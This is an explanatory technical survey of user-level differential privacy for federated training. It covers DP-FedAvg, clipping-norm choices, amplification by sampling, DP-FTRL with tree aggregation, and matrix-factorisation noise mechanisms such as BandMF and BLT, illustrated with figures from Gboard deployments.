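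A server that publishes the same statistic repeatedly can do better than pay for each release separately. Kalinin, Najar and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy*, study a running average. Observations arrive one at a time, and after each of them the server publishes the average so far. If the rows of a matrix X are the n observations, the n averages are AX, where row t of A starts with t entries of 1/t and is zero after that. The researchers split A into a product BC, add Gaussian noise Z to CX, and multiply the result by B:

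B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ.

Only the release of one noisy version of CX uses the privacy budget, and all n averages are computed from it by post-processing. The errors in successive averages are correlated, and a good choice of C keeps them small. To make the guarantee user-level, the researchers require a minimum gap between two contributions from the same person, which also limits each person to at most k contributions.

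With their choice of C, the typical error is proportional to √(k/n) when k is small compared to n. Adding independent noise to each observation gives √(k · ln n / n), which is about three times as large for 10,000 observations, ignoring constant factors. Kalinin and colleagues also prove that several families of matrices used in practice can't improve on √(k/n) by more than a constant factor. Their lower bound for arbitrary matrices is weaker, so a better method may exist.

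If everyone contributes k times, n/k is the number of people. By this formula, 10,000 observations from 100 people give about the same privacy error as one observation from each. More data from the same people makes the average more representative of them, but it doesn't reduce the privacy error. The method also requires n and k in advance, so people can't keep contributing forever under one budget. It only covers running averages, so a company that trains several different models still has to add up the models' privacy budgets.

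### Separate budgets for records and people

An algorithm can have privacy guarantees for several units at once. *How to DP-fy Your Data* suggests, for example, stating a strong guarantee for single examples and a weaker one for users, so that people can look at the one that addresses their concern.

*Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) goes further and lets each record and each person have their own ε. In its banking example, a coffee purchase needs less protection than a large cash deposit. If the whole dataset has a single ε, user-level DP protects each record at least as well as record-level DP would, but this is not necessarily true with individual budgets. Suppose a customer has ε = 2 and the bank requires ε = 0.1 for large deposits. A guarantee for the customer alone would allow the deposit to affect the output far more than the bank permits. When several banks pool their data,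 no single bank can choose a customer budget that suits all the others' rules.

In outline, their method picks a threshold τ and discards records that require an ε below τ. It treats the remaining records as if they required ε = τ, and keeps only as many per person as fit into that person's budget. With τ = 0.1, a customer with a budget of 1 keeps at most ten records. An ordinary record-level algorithm can then process the kept records. A high τ excludes the most sensitive records, while a low τ adds more noise, so the method uses some of the budget to find a good value.

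Ding and colleagues report errors that were on average 16.56 times smaller than those of the best alternative in each test, with a median of 6.61. They tested counts, sums and maximums, but not model training. They also assume that every record belongs to exactly one person.

### Messages about other people

Many messages concern more than one person. Suppose Anna texts a friend that her brother Ben is ill. User-level DP limits how much the model depends on Anna's messages. Ben's own guarantee doesn't cover her text, because it only compares training with and without the data on his phone. If five relatives write about the illness, group privacy still gives some protection, but with five times the ε.

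*It's My Data Too* gives a privacy guarantee for email that treats each message as belonging to its recipients as well as its sender. To provide this guarantee, a company first selects a subset of the data in which nobody has more than k examples. Finding the largest such subset is easy if each example has one owner, but NP-hard if examples have several, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The paper's approximate method tends to keep emails with few recipients, which changes the data the model learns from.

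Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, propose a faster algorithm for very large datasets. In each round, many users propose records in parallel, and the algorithm keeps a record only if all its owners agree. Shared ownership also makes it harder to strengthen the privacy guarantee through random sampling. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) considers a sampling method that divides the data into b parts, with all of each user's examples in a single part. If every pair of users shares one example, this method can keep only about 1/b of the examples.

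These methods require someone to know who each message is connected to, and that is difficult when the messages stay on people's phones. They also leave out Ben, who neither sent nor received Anna's text.

*User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2022) offers some protection for people who are only mentioned in the data. Its unit of privacy is one user together with one sensitive entity, such as a name, a phone number or a place. Two datasets are adjacent if one lacks all of that user's sentences and every sentence, by any user, that contains the entity. If Anna and her relatives mention Ben by name, the guarantee covers all those sentences together.

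The method relies on software to find the entities. In the researchers' datasets, one such program found over 94% of the sensitive information that human workers had marked. To cover what the software misses, Lai and colleagues treat every sentence without a detected entity as its own entity. This protects the sentence, but if the software misses a name in 20 such sentences by different people, the guarantee covers each sentence separately rather than all 20 together. The guarantee also doesn't protect Ben across messages that refer to him only as "my brother".

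## How can a model be trained so that no one user changes it much?

The usual method is DP-FedAvg, a version of federated averaging that McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It caps how far any one user can move the model in a round, then adds enough noise to hide a movement of that size. In *DP-LAC*, Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) still call it the de facto algorithm for federated learning with differential privacy.

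Federated averaging suits this purpose because it already produces one update per user. A person's data affects the model in a round only through that update, however many examples the person has, so limiting the update is enough. In ordinary training, a batch mixes examples from many people, and one person's examples appear in many batches, so there is no single update per person to limit.

The updates are also large, since each one combines many steps of local training. Large updates withstand noise better, and the model needs fewer rounds. McMahan and colleagues tried a variant in which each user computes a single gradient per round, and it took far more rounds to reach the same accuracy. Each extra round weakens the privacy guarantee. With 5,000 users per round, ε rises from 3.81 after 3,000 rounds to 8.92 after 20,000.

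### One round of DP-FedAvg

1. The server includes each user in the round with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Each selected user's device trains the current model on the user's own data and computes the update Δ.
3. The device clips the update. If its length ‖Δ‖ is greater than the clipping norm S, the device multiplies every entry by S/‖Δ‖. This shortens the update to S without changing its direction.
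4. The server multiplies each clipped update by the user's weight, adds them up, and divides the sum by qW, where W is the total weight of all users in the population.
5. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of this average, and adds the result to the model.

A user's weight grows with the number of examples they hold, up to a maximum of 1. In the 2017 experiment every user had a weight of 1, so qW was the expected number of users in a round.

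The server divides by the expected number of users, even though it knows the actual number, because otherwise one more user would also change how much everyone else's update counts. With a fixed denominator, adding or removing a user changes the average by at most S/(qW). McMahan and colleagues also tested an average that divides by the actual total weight unless that is very small. Their bound on its sensitivity is twice as large, so it needs twice the noise, and it worked no better. The fixed denominator does introduce a small error. If 5,100 users take part instead of the expected 5,000, the average comes out 2% too large.

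The noise is the sensitivity multiplied by the noise multiplier z:

σ = zS/(qW).

With S = 15, an expected 5,000 users per round and z = 1, this gives σ = 15/5,000 = 0.003. The server adds noise to each of the model's 1.35 million parameters, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.003 × √1,350,000 ≈ 3.5. The average update can have a length of up to 15. With only 100 users per round, σ would be 0.15 and the noise vector's length would be about 174, more than ten times that maximum. In the experiments, noise of σ = 0.2 destroyed the model's accuracy.

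### How random sampling strengthens the guarantee

Because the server picks users at random, an observer can't be sure who took part in a round. This uncertainty gives each user extra protection, which researchers call amplification by sampling.

Suppose that a round is (ε, δ)-differentially private for someone who certainly takes part. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome without that user's data, and P₁ the probability with it, so that P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ. If the user takes part with probability q, the outcome has probability

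(1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ ≤ [1 + q(e^ε − 1)] · P₀ + qδ.

The round's ε therefore falls to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), and its δ to qδ. If q is 1%, an ε of 1 becomes about 0.017.

Applying this formula to each round and adding the results would overstate the total privacy loss. DP-FedAvg uses a more precise method, the moments accountant, first developed for DP-SGD. Let L be the privacy loss of one sampled and noisy round. For many values of λ, the accountant computes a bound on ln E[e^(λL)], where E is the average over the algorithm's randomness. It adds the bounds for each λ over all rounds, then uses the λ that gives the smallest ε for the chosen δ.

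Secret random sampling greatly lowers ε in the 2017 result. With 763,430 users and 5,000 per round, the average user takes part in about 33 of 5,000 rounds. At z = 1, each participation has ρ = 0.5. If an observer knew which rounds a user was in, the average user's total ρ would be 16.5, and the standard formula would give ε ≈ 53 at δ = 10⁻⁹. With secret random sampling, the moments accountant gives ε = 4.6.

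A large population can also support very long training. McMahan and colleagues calculated ε for z = 1 and various numbers of users n, with δ slightly below 1/n. With a million users and 1,000 sampled per round, ε is 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after 1,000 and 8.13 after a million. If the server samples 10,000 per round instead, ε reaches 187 after a million rounds. With a billion users and 1,000 sampled per round, ε stays below 0.9 for all million rounds.

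These figures assume that nobody can predict the random choices. Kairouz and colleagues point out that both the sampling and the noise must come from a cryptographically secure random number generator. Someone who could predict the noise could subtract it.

### The 2017 experiment

McMahan and colleagues tested DP-FedAvg on public Reddit posts, as a stand-in for what people type on their phones. They excluded users with fewer than 1,600 words, which left 763,430 users, and cut each remaining user's text to 1,600 words. The network predicted the next word from a dictionary of 10,000, and its accuracy was the share of words for which its top prediction was correct.

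Without differential privacy, the model reached 17.5% accuracy after 4,120 rounds with 100 users per round. The private version reached the same accuracy at (4.6, 10⁻⁹)-DP after 4,980 rounds with 5,000 users per round. It used 24.9 million user updates compared with 412,000, or about 60 times the computation.

The table shows the results after 5,000 rounds, all with z = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. The model without privacy reached 17.62%.

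| Users per round | S | σ | ε with 763,430 users | ε with 100 million users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 4.63 | 1.15 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 10 | 0.006 | 2.31 | 0.99 | 17.04% |
| 1,250 | 15 | 0.012 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 16.33% |

With 763,430 users, lowering ε from 4.63 to 2.04 reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. With 100 million users, the most accurate model would have ε = 1.15, and the others would have an ε hardly any lower. Even the largest loss in the table is smaller than the 2.5 percentage points that McMahan and colleagues saw a model lose from training on the wrong kind of text. A model trained with noise on what people really type could therefore be more accurate than one trained without noise on something else.

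The accuracies are estimates, because training with thousands of users per round took too much computation to repeat for every setting. McMahan and colleagues trained with 100 users per round, added noise with the σ that a larger cohort would need, and assumed that the larger cohort would be equally accurate. They checked this once, at σ = 0.012, where 100 and 1,250 users per round gave almost identical accuracy throughout training.

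Later evidence supports the assumption. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to training with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. On more than three Gboard tasks, the larger cohort gave similar or slightly better accuracy. *pfl-research* (2024), which presents software for simulating private federated learning, still uses the same shortcut, provided the small cohort is big enough to train a good model without noise.

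### How many users it takes

In the 2017 experiment, training with privacy took more computation but did not reduce accuracy. A larger cohort spreads the same noise over more people. ε grows only moderately as long as the cohort is a small part of the population, so using a large cohort requires a large population.

Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) proposed a similar algorithm at the same time in *Differentially Private Federated Learning* and tested it with far fewer clients. Each client held 600 images of handwritten digits, usually of only two different digits. The researchers fixed ε at 8 and stopped training when δ reached a limit.

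| Clients | Limit on δ | Rounds before the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻³ | 11 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 54 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 412 | 96% |
| 100, without privacy | – | 380 | 97% |

With 100 clients, about half took part in each round, so sampling gave little protection and the privacy budget ran out after 11 rounds. The larger groups did better because each client was hidden among more others. Their data was no more varied, since 100 clients with 600 images each already used the whole collection and the researchers repeated images to supply the rest. Geyer and colleagues thought even the weaker models could help a few hundred hospitals, because no client could have trained a model for all ten digits on its own.

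They also found that using more clients per round as training progressed helped. Early on, the clients' updates are large and similar, so a few clients represent the rest well enough. Later the updates become smaller and less alike, and the server needs more of them to distinguish their common direction from the noise.

A table of settings in *POPri* (2025), a paper on private synthetic data, shows that population size and cohort size have different effects. The table gives the noise multiplier that DP-FedAvg needs for ε = 1. Dividing the multiplier by the cohort size gives the noise in the average update as a share of the clipping norm.

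| Users in total | Users per round | Noise multiplier | Noise in the average, relative to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.3 | 1.93% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| 133,000 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 9.9 | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 19.3 | 0.19% |
| 133,000 | 133,000 | 19.3 | 0.015% |

Increasing the number of users from 1,000 to 10,000 while keeping the cohort at 1,000 reduces the noise almost eightfold without adding computation per round. With 10,000 users, raising the cohort from 1,000 to 10,000 takes ten times as much computation and reduces the noise by less than a quarter, because a larger cohort weakens the amplification. Once half the users take part in every round, doubling the cohort nearly doubles the multiplier, which cancels nearly all the benefit of averaging over more people.

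When only a small share of users takes part, the multiplier is close to 1 and falls very slowly as the population grows, so reducing the noise further requires a larger cohort. The 2017 experiment was in this range, since its 5,000 users were less than 1% of the population. A group of 100 hospitals is too small to reach it.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) predicts a private model's error from this ratio of noise to batch size, the model's size, and the number of training steps. A larger cohort improves the ratio, but *Toward provably private learning from federated data* notes that each additional user in a round speeds up learning less than the one before. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger cohort also means fewer rounds, and eventually too few for the model to learn well.

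### Choosing the clipping norm

Flat clipping treats the whole update as one vector and limits its length to S. Developers have to balance the noise that a high limit adds against the distortion that a low one causes.

In the 2017 experiment, changing the limit S between 10 and 20 hardly mattered, but McMahan and colleagues found that a lower limit worked better late in training. After 4,885 rounds they reduced S to 7.9 and σ to 0.0048, which left the privacy loss of each round unchanged, and the model ended up more accurate than with the original values.

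A good limit is much harder to guess for a new task. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) found typical update lengths from 0.22 to 135 across six tasks. Trying many values on users' data takes a lot of computation, and each trial can leak information too. Geyer and colleagues had used the median update length in each round as the limit, but they calculated it without noise, which they acknowledged, strictly speaking, violated privacy.

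Andrew and colleagues made this idea private. Along with its update, each device sends one bit that tells the server whether the update was within the current limit. The server adds noise to the count of these bits, computes the fraction b of updates within the limit, and sets

S_new = S · exp(−0.2 · (b − 0.5)).

The limit S falls by about 6% after a round in which 80% of updates are within it, and rises by about 10% after a round in which none are. It settles at the median update length, and takes about 25 rounds to get there if it starts ten times too low. Counting the updates within the limit uses very little of the privacy budget. With 100 users per round and an overall noise multiplier of 1, it increases the noise on the updates by only 0.5%.

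On five of the six tasks, this method did about as well as the best fixed limit the researchers found afterwards. On the sixth, which used Stack Overflow posts and where a very low limit worked best, it scored 51.5%, compared with 56.1% for the best fixed limit. These tests used 100 users per round and little noise, so they too depend on the assumption that larger cohorts behave the same way.

Adaptive clipping did less well in Google's Gboard. Xu and colleagues report that it failed on the German next-word model, which made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. They don't say why, but one possible reason is that their version could change the limit only when it restarted its noise-generating procedure, first after 128 rounds and then every 1,024, so a bad estimate could have lasted a long time. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) describes the method's theoretical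 properties as "largely unexplored" before its own analysis.

Xu and colleagues found that a fixed clipping limit was more robust than an adaptive one with large cohorts, and the final models were as good or slightly better. They still used adaptive clipping to find the limit, in short trial runs with 500 phones per round. For British English, the estimate levelled off and they fixed the limit at 5. Good values were similar across Gboard's languages, so they thought tuning the limit for each language might not be necessary.

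Mehmood and colleagues try to avoid tuning altogether. In the first round, each device tests several limits on its own data and votes for one, and the server picks the winner from a noisy count. After that, the server adjusts the limit using public data, which uses no further privacy budget. Whenever the model's error on that data falls, the server lowers the limit by the same proportion, on the reasoning that updates shrink as the model improves.

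They simulated 1,000 clients fine-tuning a language model to tell positive from negative film reviews. At ε = 2 their method reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for a fixed limit and 54.9% for adaptive clipping by the median or another tuned quantile. The other methods had only a third of the privacy budget for training, to account for the privacy lost in tuning them, but the gap was no smaller when every method had the full budget and used default settings. Access to suitable public data seems to matter more, since a version that relied on noisy reports from the clients instead reached only 55.0%. The public data was the benchmark's own validation set, which resembles the private data more closely than most public data would.

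### Clipping each layer separately

Updates to different layers of a neural network can differ greatly in size. Per-layer clipping gives each layer its own limit. If each of the m layers has a limit of S/√m, the whole update still can't be longer than S, so the privacy guarantee and the noise stay the same.

Suppose a network has two layers, whose updates have lengths 10 and 1, and the clipping limit S is 1. Flat clipping shrinks both updates by the same factor, to about 0.995 and 0.1. Per-layer clipping shortens each to about 0.71. This makes the smaller update about seven times as large relative to the noise as it is under flat clipping, but the two updates lose their original 10-to-1 ratio.

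In 2017, McMahan and colleagues tried clipping each group of parameters separately on a model with 11 groups and saw no significant improvement over flat clipping. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, had much more success with a network of 250 million parameters. The updates to its attention layers, which relate different parts of a recording to each other, were about ten times smaller than those to its normalisation layers, so the noise obscured them under flat clipping.

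The researchers began with a model that got 61.2% of words wrong on the new recordings. Federated training with flat clipping and noise reduced this to 31.1%, and per-layer clipping with the same noise reduced it to 21.2%. Giving larger layers higher clipping limits lowered it to 20.4%, close to the 19.1% reached without noise. The researchers combined per-layer clipping with an optimiser that also adjusts the size of each layer's steps.

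This is good evidence that per-layer clipping helps large networks cope with noise. The evidence that such a model can be private is weaker. The training data came from about 35,000 speakers, with about 1,000 in each round, and at that scale ε was 120 million. Pelikan and colleagues report ε = 7.2 by assuming that the error rate would stay the same with 70 million users and 205,000 per round. That is a 200-fold increase in users per round, whereas McMahan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had tested increases of about 13-fold.

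Clipping limits can be both adaptive and separate for each layer. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) found that in example-level training, fixed per-layer limits performed worse than flat clipping, but limits that followed each layer's typical gradient size could match flat clipping.

### What has changed since 2017

User-level private training still relies mainly on clipping and Gaussian noise, but the steps around them have changed. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) describes Rényi differential privacy as the standard tool for privacy accounting. Rényi differential privacy uses the same divergence as zCDP and gives tighter bounds on total privacy loss than the original moments accountant.

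Most developers now also train on public data first instead of starting from random parameters. McMahan and colleagues recommended doing this with public text, and Xu and colleagues later did it for Gboard with text from public web pages. This saved about 1,000 rounds of private training at the same noise level, and so used less of the privacy budget. More public training eventually stopped helping, so they used only half of the text they had.

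Because Google can't sample phones at random, it switched to DP-FTRL, an algorithm whose privacy guarantee doesn't require random sampling. Google was using it widely for Gboard's language models by February 2023, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*.

Random sampling may come back into use. In Google's newest system, phones upload encrypted data in advance and a program in protected hardware on the server does the training. The program could easily pick users at random, but the system's operator can see which uploads the program uses in each round, so Google can't claim any privacy amplification from sampling. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* suggests shuffling the uploads in a verifiable way, or having the program request more of them than it needs. Either would hide who took part, and the same noise would then give a smaller provable privacy budget.

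## How can the guarantee hold when devices come and go?

DP-FedAvg gets much of its privacy from the server choosing users secretly and at random, which it can't do when phones join only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Google instead uses DP-FTRL, in which the server adds noise that partly cancels out over the rounds and each phone limits how often it takes part.

### Why the server can't sample phones at random

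*Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) notes that a phone's availability depends on battery level, usage and network conditions, often in ways the server has no information about. The number of available phones also rises and falls over the day. According to Daly and colleagues, Google's system copes with slow phones and dropouts by inviting more phones than it needs, and Meta's does so by letting phones report at different times.

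The calculation behind amplification by sampling assumes that each user has the same small chance of being in a round. Suppose only 7,000 phones are available at some hour and the round needs 6,500. Each phone then has a 93% chance of taking part, so anyone who knows a phone was charging at that hour can be nearly certain that it took part.

The 2021 survey therefore called for a protocol that handles changing availability and dropouts, lets each phone decide whether to take part, lets the server compute a tight (ε, δ) from what it observes, and still gives a good trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

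In an early proposal called random check-ins, phones randomise their own participation. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues object in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) that phones might then have to track how many rounds the server completes while they are available. The method also works only if many phones are available. McMahan and Thakurta give an example in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), where a server needs 1,000 phones per round and only 1,000 are available. The server must either take them all, so the selection is no longer random, or stop and wait for more.

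Google started using DP-FedAvg on phones in 2020. Its tests ruled out some forms of memorisation, but without random sampling the company could not give a meaningful formal guarantee.

### Adding noise to running sums

DP-FTRL stands for "differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader", after an older family of algorithms that compute each new model from the sum of all gradients so far. Kairouz and colleagues based it on the fact that, in the simplest form of training, the current model is the starting model plus the sum of all updates. The noise in that sum therefore matters more than the noise in any single update. If the server adds independent noise in every round, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

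The original version of DP-FTRL reduces this growth with a method called tree aggregation:

1. The phones that are available train the model and clip their updates, as in DP-FedAvg.
2. The server adds up the updates in each round. It also computes sums over blocks of 2, 4, 8 and more rounds.
3. It adds Gaussian noise once to the sum of each block.
4. To get the running sum, it combines as few blocks as possible. After seven rounds, it uses the block for rounds 1–4, the block for rounds 5–6, and round 7 alone.
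5. It subtracts the previous noisy running sum from the new one, and uses the difference as the noisy update for this round.

After seven rounds, the running sum contains noise from three blocks, whereas independent noise would have contributed seven times.

The drawback is that each update now appears in several blocks. With 2,048 rounds, it appears in 12, ranging in length from 1 to 2,048 rounds. The server therefore has to multiply the standard deviation of the noise by √12, or about 3.5, to give a phone that takes part once the same ρ as with independent noise. The running sum uses at most 11 blocks, so the standard deviation of its noise is at most √(11 × 12) ≈ 11.5 times what a single round would need. With independent noise, it would reach about 45 times that amount.

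The guarantee holds for any order of the data, even one chosen by an adversary, so it doesn't matter why a phone took part in one round and not in another. Dropouts don't weaken the guarantee either, because the server adds all the noise. But users have to trust the server to add it.

In tests on image and text data, DP-FTRL did much better than DP-SGD without amplification at every privacy level. It also beat DP-SGD with amplification when ε was moderate or large. At smaller ε, it could match amplified DP-SGD with modestly more computation.

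### Cancelling earlier noise

In tree aggregation, the server already removes some of the noise it added earlier. After round 2, for example, it replaces the noise for round 1 with the noise for the block of rounds 1–2. Matrix factorisation lets designers choose how the noise cancels.

Let row t of the matrix X be the sum of the clipped updates in round t, and let row t of A contain t ones followed by zeros. The running sums are then AX. As in the method for running averages by Kalinin and colleagues, the server splits A into a product BC and adds independent Gaussian noise Z to CX:

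B(CX + Z) = A(X + C⁻¹Z).

The right-hand side shows how the server can do this during training, by adding row t of C⁻¹Z to the sum of the updates in round t. If C is the identity matrix, the noise is independent across rounds. Tree aggregation corresponds to another choice of C, and researchers can search for choices that give less error at the same level of privacy.

Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, explain the idea with a very simple choice, in which the server draws fresh noise each round and subtracts a share λ of the previous round's fresh noise. With four rounds and λ = ½, it works like this:

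| Round | Noise added in this round | Noise in the running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | z₁ |
| 2 | z₂ − ½z₁ | ½z₁ + z₂ |
| 3 | z₃ − ½z₂ | ½z₁ + ½z₂ + z₃ |
| 4 | z₄ − ½z₃ | ½z₁ + ½z₂ + ½z₃ + z₄ |

If each z has variance 1, the noise in the final running sum has variance ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.75. Independent noise would give a variance of 4.

This cancellation also helps an attacker. Let x₁ and x₂ be the sums of the updates in the first two rounds. The server releases x₁ + z₁ and then x₂ + z₂ − ½z₁. An attacker can add half of the first release to the second and get

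½x₁ + x₂ + z₂.

The noise z₁ has disappeared, and x₁ appears a second time at half strength. It likewise appears at quarter strength in round 3 and at one-eighth strength in round 4. The squared effect of one update is therefore 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 ≈ 1.33, so the server has to increase the noise variance by the same factor to keep ρ unchanged. The final variance is 1.75 × 1.33 ≈ 2.3, still well below 4.

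The advantage grows with the number of rounds. Pillutla and colleagues show that λ = 1 − 1/√n is a good choice for n rounds. For 2,048 rounds, λ is about 0.978, and by their formula the noise in the running sum is at most 6.8 times what a single round would need, compared with 11.5 times for the tree and 45 times for independent noise. The best factorisations do even better for very long runs.

Individual updates become noisier, though. Pillutla and colleagues simulated 40 steps of training, using a better factorisation than the one in the table. The typical error in a single gradient was 1.70, compared with 1.10 for independent noise. But the error in the running sums was 2.34, compared with 6.02, so the model stayed closer to the path it would have taken without noise.

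### Limiting how often a phone takes part

Without secret sampling, the privacy calculation has to allow for an attacker who knows which rounds a phone was in. It therefore depends on maxP, the largest number of rounds in which any phone takes part, and minSep, the smallest number of rounds between two participations by the same phone.

Google's phones enforce the separation with a timer. After helping to train a model, a phone must wait a set period, such as three days, before training it again. Xu and colleagues set the timers in multiples of 24 hours because participation follows a daily pattern. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, considered setting the separation in rounds instead, but training could stop for lack of eligible phones if the required number of rounds were too large.

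The timer meets the survey's requirement that phones decide for themselves. The server can also compute the privacy budget from what it observes, but only after training, because the exact minSep depends on how many rounds finish before a timer runs out, and slow days have fewer rounds.

A next-word model for US English shows how the two numbers determine ρ. Google trained it with tree aggregation for 1,360 rounds with a noise multiplier of 7. No phone took part more than twice, and the two participations were at least 622 rounds apart. Each participation affects one block of every length from 1 to 512 rounds. There are ten such lengths, and the two participations can't share a block of any of them, so together they add 10 × 2 = 20 to the squared sensitivity. Both can fall in the same block of 1,024 rounds, however. If they push in the same direction, the effect on that block is twice as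 large, which adds 2² = 4. The result is

ρ = (20 + 4) / (2 × 7²) ≈ 0.245,

in line with the 0.25 that Xu and colleagues report. If the phone could take part in two successive rounds, the two participations could share every block longer than one round, and ρ would be 0.43.

This overlap is easy to miss. In the first published version of their paper, Kairouz and colleagues overlooked that a user could contribute more than once to the same block. For training with many passes over the data, their later correction raised the ε above which DP-FTRL beats amplified DP-SGD.

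Kalinin and colleagues point out that finding the worst possible pattern of participation is NP-hard for an arbitrary matrix C. The problem is much easier if every column of C has the same sequence of non-negative values, which never increase down the column and start one row lower than in the previous column. The worst case is then a phone that takes part in the first round and again as soon as the separation allows. Designers can avoid the hard problem by using matrices of this kind.

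The population limits how large minSep can be. With a cohort of m phones per round, a population of N phones can supply about N/m rounds before some phone has to take part again. This gives

minSep ≤ N/m, and maxP ≤ (number of rounds) / minSep, rounded up.

The table applies these limits to 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each. The values of ρ are estimates for tree aggregation with a noise multiplier of 7, calculated the same way as in the US English example. The values of ε come from the standard formula.

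| Phones | Largest minSep | maxP | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 153 | 20 | 5.6 | 28 |
| 16.6 million | about 2,550 | 2 | 0.22 | 4.8 |

With one million phones, each can take part ten times as often. This makes ρ about 25 times as large, because participations that are close together share more of the long blocks.

A smaller cohort would allow a longer separation, but a larger cohort can tolerate more noise, which usually matters more. In one test with Brazilian phones, McMahan and colleagues increased the cohort from 6,500 to 12,000 and nearly doubled the noise. The separation fell from 2,001 to 1,181 rounds, so a phone could take part twice during the 2,000 rounds of training. Even so, ρ fell from 0.022 to 0.014, and accuracy stayed about the same.

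### BLT and other recent methods

Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning*, worked out how to choose the best matrices when the same data is used repeatedly. Their method did much better than DP-SGD for images with example-level DP and for language models with user-level DP. But finding the best matrices took a lot of computation for more than about 10,000 training steps, so they also designed a faster, slightly less accurate method.

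BandMF, a later version, was the first matrix factorisation method used in a production federated system. It restricts the non-zero entries of C to a band near the diagonal. On one Gboard model, replacing tree aggregation with BandMF lowered ρ from 0.52 to 0.24, with all other settings the same.

With BandMF, developers have to estimate the number of rounds and minSep before training. They can't continue past the planned number of rounds, and the guarantee gets worse quickly if the actual minSep is smaller than they expected. The server also has to store a number of noise vectors equal to the band's width, typically several hundred, and each vector has one entry per model parameter. For a model with 6.4 million parameters and a band width of 400, that is about 2.6 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each.

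McMahan and colleagues solve both problems with the buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism. They took it from earlier work in which each phone takes part only once and extended it to repeated participation. In a Toeplitz matrix, each entry depends only on how many rounds apart its row and column are. The server doesn't store the past noise vectors separately but keeps a few buffers, each a fading total of the noise it has added so far. In each round it draws fresh noise z, computes the noise to add, and updates the buffers s₁ to s_d:

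added noise = z − (ω₁s₁ + … + ω_d s_d)

new s_j = θ_j · s_j + added noise.

The numbers θ set how quickly the buffers fade, and the numbers ω set how much of each buffer the server subtracts. A single buffer with ω = θ = ½ gives the four-round example in the table above.

Four buffers were enough in practice. Eight numbers then describe the noise pattern, and the server stores about 26 million values for the same 6.4-million-parameter model, compared with the roughly 70 million that tree aggregation would need. BLT also works for any number of rounds and tolerates poor estimates of minSep.

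In a test on Stack Overflow posts with 2,052 rounds and six participations per user, BLT with three buffers predicted 23.1% of words correctly at ε = 2. BandMF reached 23.2% with a band of 342, and tree aggregation reached 22.5%. At ε = 8, BLT and BandMF were practically equal in accuracy, although BLT's calculated error in the running sums was about 6% higher. McMahan and colleagues consider it an open question which measure of that error best predicts the trained model's accuracy.

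BLT did better in production, where minSep is uncertain. For the Indonesian model, ρ was 0.20 with BLT, compared with 0.94 with tree aggregation, and accuracy was slightly higher. For the model for Spanish in Spain, ρ was 0.16 with BLT, compared with 0.29 with BandMF, and accuracy was about the same. The BandMF matrix for the Spanish model assumed a minSep of 400 rounds, but the actual value was about 300.

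More recent work tries to simplify the choice of matrices. *Back to Square Roots* (2025) gives an optimal bound on the error when data is used repeatedly. The name refers to splitting A into two equal factors, so that C is the square root of A. In round 4, the server then adds

z₄ − ½z₃ − ⅛z₂ − (1/16)z₁.

A banded inverse method drops the older terms in this formula, so the server keeps only the most recent noise vectors. With only the first two terms, the square-root method is the same as in the four-round example. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) argues that cancelling recent noise is most likely to help the model. It replaces the square root with an arbitrary power γ of the matrix, which changes how much of the earlier noise the server subtracts. This method extends *DP-λCGD* (2026), which uses a narrower band.

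### Gboard's models from 2022 to 2024

Google used tree aggregation to train its 2022 Spanish next-word model, its first model with a formal guarantee (ρ = 0.81). McMahan and Thakurta report that training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round and each phone participating at most once every 24 hours. They note that the US Census Bureau chose a weaker guarantee (ρ = 2.63) for the 2020 census, although the two guarantees cover very different kinds of data.

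By 2023, Google had more than twenty language models with ρ between 0.2 and 2. Much of the improvement came from longer timers. For Spanish in Spain, Xu and colleagues increased the timer from 24 to 144 hours, which raised minSep from 313 to 526 rounds and helped lower ρ from 0.81 to 0.35. For US English, they increased the timer from 48 to 144 hours and halved the number of rounds. A phone could then take part at most twice instead of seven times, and ρ fell from 1.31 to 0.25.

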